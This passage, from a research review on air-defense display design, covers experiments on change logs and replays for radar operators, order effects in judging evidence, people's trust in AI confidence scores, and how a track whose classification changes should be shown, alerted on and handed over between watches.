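| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft, during the replay only | Nearly 80% |
| Markers | Triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most wrong reports |
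| CHEX | The log | 100%, with the fewest wrong reports |

People who used CHEX were 57 percent faster than those with no aid. They took an average of 1 second to report a change that happened while they were watching, compared with 17 seconds for those with no aid, and 10 seconds to report one that happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds.

Plain replay was slower than no aid in an analysis that accounted for how hard each type of change was to see. In the simpler comparison of overall times, only CHEX differed clearly from the other conditions. Replaying a two-minute interruption takes six seconds, and the person must still notice the change as it goes by. A replay shows the same moving symbols that people fail to monitor in real time, only faster. Even so, participants pressed the replay button more than 30 times in each scenario, about once every 30 seconds, and used it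 no less in the last scenario than in the first.

The permanent markers failed in a different way. A triangle showed that an aircraft had changed but not how, so people often guessed. A display that merely flashes when a track's class changes would have the same problem, because the symbol would show only the new class by the time the operator looked. Adding the old class, as in "was airliner", would remove the need to guess.

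The perfect score for CHEX calls for some caution. The simulation's software had a record of every significant change, and the log listed exactly the events that participants had to report, so their task was largely to copy entries from one part of the screen to another. The experiment is good evidence that a linked table presents changes better than a replay or a set of markers, but it did not test a log with false or missing entries, which a real classifier would produce.

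### The same log in a busier task

Nobody's job in a real combat information center is only to report changes, so Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tested a copy of the log in a simulation that also gave participants other tasks. They split 51 students into one group with the log and one without.

Each student defended a ship against aircraft on a radar screen. Five cues determined how threatening an aircraft was: its origin, its altitude, its IFF status, its military emissions and whether it carried weapons. An aircraft counted as hostile if four or five cues were threatening, uncertain if two or three were, and non-hostile if fewer were. The students had to classify each aircraft, judge how soon a hostile one would reach the ship, and shoot it down with missiles they could launch only one at a time. They also had to recheck classified aircraft,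 because some later became hostile. A four-minute scenario contained 33 changes, and eight of them turned an aircraft hostile.

Students with the log missed 14.9 percent of those critical changes, compared with 13.2 percent for students without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Students with the log also reported more mental load, averaging 7.2 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.3, and significantly more hostile aircraft hit their ship.

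Eye-tracking cameras showed that participants looked at the log only 2.4 percent of the time, or about six seconds per scenario. They were also more likely to look directly at a changed aircraft, or at its entry in the log, and still not respond.

The researchers then gave 39 other students the same simulation with change detection as the only task. The computer now classified the aircraft, and the students only had to press a button when one became hostile. This time, students who had the log missed significantly fewer changes, responded faster and reported less mental load (6.0 compared with 7.2). They spent 11.5 percent of the time looking at the log.

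Even then, the students used the log very unevenly. On average they made 46 percent of their aircraft selections through the log instead of the radar, but the standard deviation was also 46 percentage points, close to the largest possible with that average, so some students must have used the log for nearly all their selections and others for almost none. This suggests that people may differ a lot in whether they want such a tool, even when they have time for it.

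An earlier experiment with the same simulation had a similar result. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (2015), Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues interrupted 62 students for 24 seconds at a time with questions about their mission. Some students had a table of changes, some had a timeline that showed when each aircraft would reach the ship, and some had no aid. After an interruption, students with the table took 2.6 seconds to resume work, compared with 3.0 seconds for those with the timeline and 2.1 seconds for those with no aid.

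Students with the table also reported more mental load and time pressure. They defended the ship somewhat less well than students without an aid, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for students with the timeline.

The experiment gave the table little chance to be useful, however. To keep the comparisons fair, the researchers made sure that no aircraft became hostile during an interruption or within 20 seconds of one. A log like this is most useful when something important happens while the operator is away, so the results measure the drawbacks of having it on the screen better than the benefits.

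### Why the log helped in one task and not the other

Vallières and colleagues attribute the difference to how much attention a person has to spare. Reading a log and deciding whether to read it both take time. A person who is only looking for changes has that time and saves effort by using the log, but a person who is also classifying aircraft and firing missiles must take the time from other tasks.

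They explain the students' behavior with a model in which people look at a part of a display if it stands out, takes little effort to reach, is likely to contain something new, and is valuable for the task. The log did badly on all four counts in the busy version. Its entries looked alike, it was on the opposite side of the screen from the cues, and three-quarters of the changes it listed didn't matter. It was directly useful for only one of the students' four tasks, while the radar was useful for all of them.

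This convincingly explains why participants neglected the log. It is less clear why a panel they looked at for six seconds in four minutes should let more aircraft hit the ship. The researchers suggest that repeatedly deciding whether to look was a burden. The cause may instead have been the radar picture, which was made slightly smaller to fit the log, though the researchers think this effect was negligible because the symbols stayed the same size. A group with a blank panel in place of the log would have shown whether the smaller picture mattered.

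The logs also differed: the one in the 2005 experiment listed only significant changes and made a sound when it added one, while the one in the 2016 experiments silently listed every change. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2016 log helped the students who had nothing else to do. But a short list of important changes takes less attention to read, so it might have done better in the busy task. Vallières and colleagues recommend moving important changes to the top or showing them on the radar. They warn that software would sometimes rank the changes wrongly, and that operators might then rely on it too much or stop trusting it.

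The method of counting missed changes may also have hidden some benefit of the log. In the busy task, a student who took any action on an aircraft within 15 seconds of its change got credit for detecting it. Students were constantly checking aircraft, so they must sometimes have received credit by luck, which would make any real difference between the groups look smaller. This problem doesn't affect the count of hits on the ship, which is the stronger evidence against the log.

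The TADMUS officers were also busy, yet they used their display and did better with it. Observers who checked once a minute found them attending to it 66 percent of the time. Unlike the students, they were experts working in teams. Their display also showed a track's history next to the data they needed for their main task, while the students had to look at a separate log. The TADMUS test can't establish which of these differences mattered, but designers can most easily control where the history appears.

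### Which changes the experiments tested

A log of maneuvers is not the same as a log of classifications, so it matters what changed in each experiment.

| Experiment | What changed | Class or identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Durlach and Chen | A symbol's color, drawing, position or presence | Both, measured separately |
| Smallman and St. John's first test | Course, speed, emissions and similar behavior | Neither |
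| St. John and colleagues | Distance from the ship, altitude, speed, course, or a new aircraft | Neither |
| Vallières and colleagues, busy task | Threat level, which the student worked out from five cues | Threat level, based partly on evidence of identity |
| Vallières and colleagues, changes only | Threat level, which the computer assigned | Threat level, assigned by machine |

In the 2005 experiment, about half the significant changes were aircraft crossing a range ring, a circle on the map at a set distance from the ship. These were the easiest to work out from the current picture, because an aircraft just inside a ring has probably just crossed it. People with no aid or with a replay took longer to identify the other changes, while the type of change made no difference for people using CHEX.

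A change of class may be harder to work out than any of these, because the symbol shows only the current class. In the 2016 experiments, every aircraft that turned hostile also visibly changed its speed or course, so the students had a clue on the radar. But a classifier can change an aircraft's label while the aircraft flies straight on. An operator without a history would have even less chance of noticing that change, so the log might help more with changes of class than it did with changes of motion.

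However, every change in the tests of the log was real, so when the table recorded a turn, the simulated aircraft had turned. A change in classification may instead result from glare, a closer view or a swapped track, and the operator has to decide which. People who used CHEX found changes faster, but they did not have to judge whether a change was genuine. To support that judgement, the log entry would have to include some evidence. For example, adding "camera only, another aircraft within 300 metres" to "airliner to drone" would help an operator recognize a possible swap.

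Class also needs a different kind of plot, because classes have no natural order. The TADMUS profile can show a descent as a falling line because altitude is a number. For class, a designer could draw a strip divided into labeled segments, each as long as the time the track spent in that class. A track that had been classified as an airliner for 40 seconds and a drone for three would have one long segment and one short one, and a track whose class kept changing would have many short ones. The operator could recognize either pattern without reading a list, but would still need the list to see the reasons.

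Flicker is a more serious problem for a log. The log in the 2005 experiment gained about two entries a minute, and the one in the 2016 experiments had to record about eight changes a minute, most of them irrelevant. A single track whose label changes with every frame of 30-frame-a-second video would add 1,800 entries a minute. The log therefore has to record changes in the track class, which the software produces by combining the frame labels, and probably only changes that last. Requiring a change to last three seconds would remove nearly all of the flicker, but real changes would be logged three seconds late.

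## How operators react to a changing classification and what to show by default

An operator who notices that a track's class has changed must then judge what the change means. People often judge the same reports differently when they see them in a different order, or as a summary instead of one at a time, and some give far too much weight to the latest report. A steady label with one short line about its last change seems the best default for a busy operator, but most of the evidence for it comes from experiments with other tasks.

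### Order effects

An order effect occurs when the same evidence leads to different judgments because it arrived in a different order. Bayes' rule produces no order effect for independent reports about a fixed class, because multiplying the odds in any order gives the same result. But people's judgments often end up closer to the last report (a recency effect) or the first (a primacy effect).

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth developed their belief-adjustment model to predict when this happens. In the model, people start from their current belief and adjust it after each report. When the belief is strong, a report against it has more effect (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*) and a report in favor has less (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

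Let *S* be the belief that a track is hostile, and *e* the strength of a new report, both between 0 and 1. Leaving out the constants for how sensitive a particular person is to evidence, the model is

report for "hostile": new *S* = *S* + (1 − *S*) × *e*,

report against "hostile": new *S* = *S* − *S* × *e*.

Take two opposing reports, each with a strength of 0.6:

| Order | Start | After first report | After second report |
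|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

A correct calculation would end at 0.50 in both cases. Under Bayes' rule, a contrary report also lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, but the model makes the difference too large. The report against "hostile" should lower a belief of 0.80 by 0.30, but the model lowers it by 0.48.

When all the reports agree, their order doesn't matter. Two reports for "hostile" with strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.86 in either order. The model predicts recency only for mixed evidence, which is also when an operator is most likely to want a track's history. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this pattern. The effect was larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart, and training did not eliminate it.

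Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, found a recency effect in a task much closer to air defense. Forty students used a simulated combat information center, originally built for the US Navy, to decide whether an approaching aircraft was friendly. They could check whether it was on a commercial air route and whether it answered a radio warning by identifying itself as a commercial flight. The probability that the aircraft was friendly was 80 percent after either favorable result alone, 94 percent after two favorable results, and 50 percent after conflicting results.

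Each student practiced on 50 aircraft and learned after each one whether their decision was right. Half always got the route first, and the other half always got the radio result first. When an aircraft was off the route but identified itself as commercial, students who got the radio result last were significantly more likely to call it friendly. The opposite conflict produced a similar difference, but it could have been due to chance.

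The students then rated their belief about one more aircraft, which was off the route and identified itself by radio as commercial. They rated it as significantly friendlier when they learned about the radio reply last. They had learned most of the probabilities from fifty rounds of feedback, but the order effect remained. *The relation between order effects and frequency learning in tactical decision making* (1998) reports three experiments in which the recency effect also persisted when people used the base rates correctly. Longer practice may help, since the recency effect in another tactical task faded with training and eventually disappeared.

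Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot air-defense officers in simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the order in which the officers received the same information also changed how they identified aircraft and which engagement actions they took. This is better evidence about air defense than the student experiments, because the officers were doing a version of their own job.

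*Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman's summary of the research with Patriot officers, reports that officers favored their first impression when they could explain away the latest information, and the latest report when they couldn't. This held for officers working alone and in pairs. For example, an operator who thinks a track is an airliner can easily put a missing IFF reply down to a broken transponder. Transmissions from a fire-control radar are much harder to explain away, so they might overturn the same belief at once. The Navy officers in the TADMUS research, who sometimes kept their first assessment for a whole scenario, may have been explaining away later information.

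The order of events can also be real evidence. An aircraft that turns away just after a radio warning has probably responded to it, while one that turned away a minute before the warning has not, so an operator should treat the two sequences differently. Because this depends on when the aircraft turned, a history should give the time of the event rather than the time its report reached the screen.

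### A sequence compared with a summary

*The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) tested, in simplified form, whether it helps an operator who has a good current estimate to have watched the reports behind it. Participants saw four signals about which of two possibilities was true and stated a probability after each one. Each signal was right 60 or 80 percent of the time, depending on the group. In a separate task, the same people received a starting probability and a single signal.

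After seeing a new signal, Sarnoff's participants held more extreme beliefs if they had watched the earlier signals than if they had been told the probability those signals implied, such as 70 percent. The new signal should have led to the same belief in both cases, but the difference was as much as 15 percentage points, roughly the effect of one extra signal. Watching evidence build up can therefore make people surer than a summary of the same evidence would. The result doesn't show that either format is generally more accurate, because participants were close to the correct probabilities on average.

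Most participants were not affected by the order of the signals, but between a quarter and a third overreacted when the last signal contradicted the others. Suppose three signals favor "drone" and one favors "airliner", and each is right 80 percent of the time. The correct probability of a drone is 94 percent in any order. In comparable sequences, this minority rated the better-supported answer 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the contradicting signal came last, and they often ended up favoring the wrong answer. When that signal came earlier, its position made almost no difference.

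This suggests that just after a label changes is a bad time for a display to ask for a decision, and that one more look could prevent some mistakes. But Sarnoff's task had no swapped tracks, broken sensors or deception, so a correct estimate already included everything useful in the history. The experiment therefore measures some of the harm a history can do, but not its main benefit.

### Reactions to an automated adviser

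A displayed confidence score can change how confident the operator feels. In an experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people made 120 decisions, some with an AI that displayed its confidence, and their own confidence moved toward the AI's. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened this effect, both while they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone. If operators react similarly, they will become more confident when a score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 because the software counted near-identical frames as independent.

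*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments with repeated conversations, in which feedback mattered even more. When participants learned the right answers, they adjusted how much they relied on the AI. Without that feedback, an AI whose earlier answers had all been wrong was just as persuasive as one whose answers had all been correct.

Air-defense operators often never learn whether a classification was right, because many tracked objects fly out of range before anyone confirms what they are. Years of watching classifications change may therefore teach operators little about which changes to believe. They would learn this better by training on recorded tracks of known objects.

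In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants watched a one-second animation of moving dots, saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, and judged from its confidence score whether it was right. The best strategy was to accept the standard AI's answers when the score was above 50 percent, and an overconfident AI's answers when it was above 75 percent. Operators on a ship might have to learn a different cutoff for each classifier, and learn a new one after a software update.

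The closest parallel to a changing classification comes from weather forecasting. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* notes that updates to an early forecast may be more accurate but inconsistent with the original, and that this inconsistency may reduce trust. Operators might likewise trust a classifier less when it corrects an earlier classification. This is a good reason to filter out flicker, but not to hide real corrections.

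None of these studies of advice tested how people judge a tracked object whose class changes. They suggest which mistakes an air-defense display might encourage, but not how common those mistakes would be.

### Three defaults

Designers have three main options for what operators see before they ask for more:

| Default | Best case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steady label, history on request | The operator is busy and most changes are noise | The operator has to suspect a change before looking for it |
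| Steady label, plus a line giving the last change and its cause | A change matters and the operator has a few seconds to check it | The line takes up space and emphasizes the latest evidence |
| All sensor outputs live | A specialist is investigating one disputed track | The operator has to combine moving, conflicting numbers |

The first default keeps the screen clear and limits how often operators overreact to a passing error. But people rarely look for something they don't expect to find. If one track in 50 has had an important change, an operator who opens histories at random will find nothing important 49 times out of 50 and will probably stop looking.

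Showing every output live hides nothing, but the display quickly becomes unreadable. If a camera updates its label every second, a radar every four seconds and a signals receiver every ten, one track produces 81 updates a minute, and 20 tracks produce 1,620. Each update that conflicts with the others could also cause a recency effect.

Operators who see a row of live outputs may also go with the class that most of them give. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies the pressure to conform when people get advice from several AIs, and counts people as relying on the AIs when they follow the majority. For a track, the majority can easily be wrong. A radar and a radio receiver may both miss what distinguishes a radio-silent drone from a bird, and one camera report relayed over a data link can look like two.

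The second default is a compromise that shows the operator that a classification has changed and gives a reason to believe or doubt the change, without requiring a click. A line beside every symbol would clutter the screen, so the software could show one only for the selected track and for tracks whose classification has changed in the past minute. If 40 tracks each have a lasting change every 20 minutes, about two extra lines will be on the screen at any time.

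The line needs careful wording because it draws attention to the latest report, which people tend to overweight. "Now drone" would make this worse. "Airliner for 8 min until 3 s ago" shows that the older label lasted much longer than the new one has, though a long run of similar frames isn't necessarily strong evidence.

The "cause" should also be something the software has measured. The software usually can't determine which of the four meanings of a changed label applies, and a confident but wrong explanation such as "camera glare" would make it easier for an operator to dismiss a real change. "Camera only, sun in view" describes the circumstances and leaves the judgment to the operator.

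Researchers could compare the three defaults by testing crews on recorded tracks with known answers. Two measures from *More Isn't Always Better* would be more useful than overall accuracy: how often people keep a correct answer when the machine is wrong, and how accurate they are when they and the machine initially disagree. The tests should include genuine changes, false changes and swapped tracks, because a display that helps with one could do harm with another.

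### When a change should interrupt the operator

An unobtrusive line of text is enough for most changes. A sound or flashing symbol takes attention away from every other track, so the software should use one only for changes that could alter what the crew does.

A change of label is a poor test of this. Suppose again that shooting down an airliner has a cost of 100 and letting a drone through has a cost of 20. If *p* is the probability of a drone, firing has the lower expected cost when

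100 × (1 − *p*) < 20 × *p*,

which means when *p* is above 83 percent. If *p* rises from 45 to 55 percent, the label changes from "airliner" to "drone", but the captain should still hold fire. If it falls from 90 to 75 percent, the label stays "drone", but the captain should no longer fire. An alert based on the label would sound in the first case and stay silent in the second.

Software should therefore raise an alert when an estimate crosses a level at which the best action changes. There may be several such levels, such as one for sending a radio warning and a higher one for firing. Hysteresis around each level would keep a fluctuating estimate from setting off repeated alerts. If one in ten lasting changes crosses a level, the 40 tracks in the earlier example would produce about one alert every five minutes instead of two every minute.

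The display should usually wait a few seconds to see whether a change lasts before alerting operators. But when a crew is about to fire, evidence that the target may be friendly or civilian should interrupt them immediately, even if it comes from a single sensor, because they can't take back a missile once it's fired. The alert should not cancel the engagement by itself, because if the target really is a missile flying at 250 metres a second, it gets 750 metres closer in three seconds. The alert should show the conflicting evidence, such as "civil IFF reply, 2 s ago".

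When many tracks change at once, one alert about the sensor they share is better than a separate alert for each.

### One track at four moments

Suppose a light civil aircraft, track 2207, and an unidentified object, track 2215, both fly toward a ship at 50 metres a second. They pass close to each other about 20 km from the ship. The table shows what the second default would display beside track 2207 if a new class must last three seconds before it appears.

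| Time | What has happened | Label | Line below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | Nothing new | Light aircraft, neutral | Unclassified until 6 min ago: camera, civil IFF reply |
| 14:03:10 | Glare makes the camera label the aircraft a drone for one second | Light aircraft, neutral | Unclassified until 7 min ago: camera, civil IFF reply |
| 14:04:30 | The tracks have crossed, and the camera has labeled 2207 a drone for three seconds | Drone, neutral | Light aircraft for 8 min until 3 s ago: camera only, 2215 passed within 200 m |
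| 14:05:00 | The operator has challenged both tracks, and only 2215 has sent the civil code | Drone, unknown | Swap with 2215 confirmed 10 s ago: civil IFF reply now from 2215 |

The glare at 14:03:10 does not appear on the main screen, though the full history records it. At 14:04:30 the software sounds an alert, because the crew would treat an approaching drone very differently from a neutral light aircraft. The symbol is still green, the color for neutral, because nobody has reviewed the identity since the tracks crossed. The line gives the operator a reason to suspect a swap and challenge both aircraft. The operator has time to do so because the objects are still more than six minutes away.

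Once the operator confirms the swap, the symbol for 2207 turns yellow. Track 2215 becomes "Light aircraft, neutral" and gets a matching line, so nobody mistakes the civil aircraft for the unidentified object.

With the first default, the screen at 14:04:30 would show only "Drone, neutral". An alert operator might find a neutral drone odd and open the history, but a busy one might see green and not check further. With the third default, the operator would see a camera score for "drone", a radar speed that fits both objects and an old civil IFF reply. These would be clues to the swap, but the operator might have learned to ignore the camera's output because glare would also have made it jump a minute earlier.

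### What to pass on at a watch handover

When one watch relieves another, the new operators inherit labels whose history they did not see. They are also busy learning the rest of the situation. Edmunds, Harris and Osman (2022), in *Applying Insights on Categorisation, Communication, and Dynamic Decision-Making*, a review built around a tactical decision at sea, note that mental load affects how people categorize things, communicate and choose. A handover requires all three, so it should be short and the system should prepare most of it:

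- Sensors that are faulty or unreliable, and since when. The new watch on the Gettysburg did not know about the IFF fault.
- Tracks whose class or identity has changed without a settled explanation.
- Labels that a person has overridden, with the reason.
- Evidence that the old watch explained away, such as a missing IFF reply put down to a broken transponder.
- Friendly and civil aircraft due in the next few hours.

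The outgoing watch is most likely to leave out evidence it has explained away, because that evidence no longer seems important. The incoming watch then takes over the classification "airliner" without learning that it depends on a guess about a transponder.

Sarnoff's results suggest that the two watches may also differ in confidence, since an officer who watched the evidence arrive could be surer of a classification than one who gets a summary of it. Passing on "hostile, 80 percent" would not fix this, and could discourage a useful second opinion. For the few disputed tracks, the new officer could look at the evidence and form a judgment before hearing the old officer's conclusion. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the same order to study AI advice, having people decide alone and then revise their decision after seeing the AI's answer. At 30 seconds a track, this would take 20 minutes for all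 40 tracks but two and a half minutes for five. If the officers disagree about a track, they should get another look at it before the old watch leaves.
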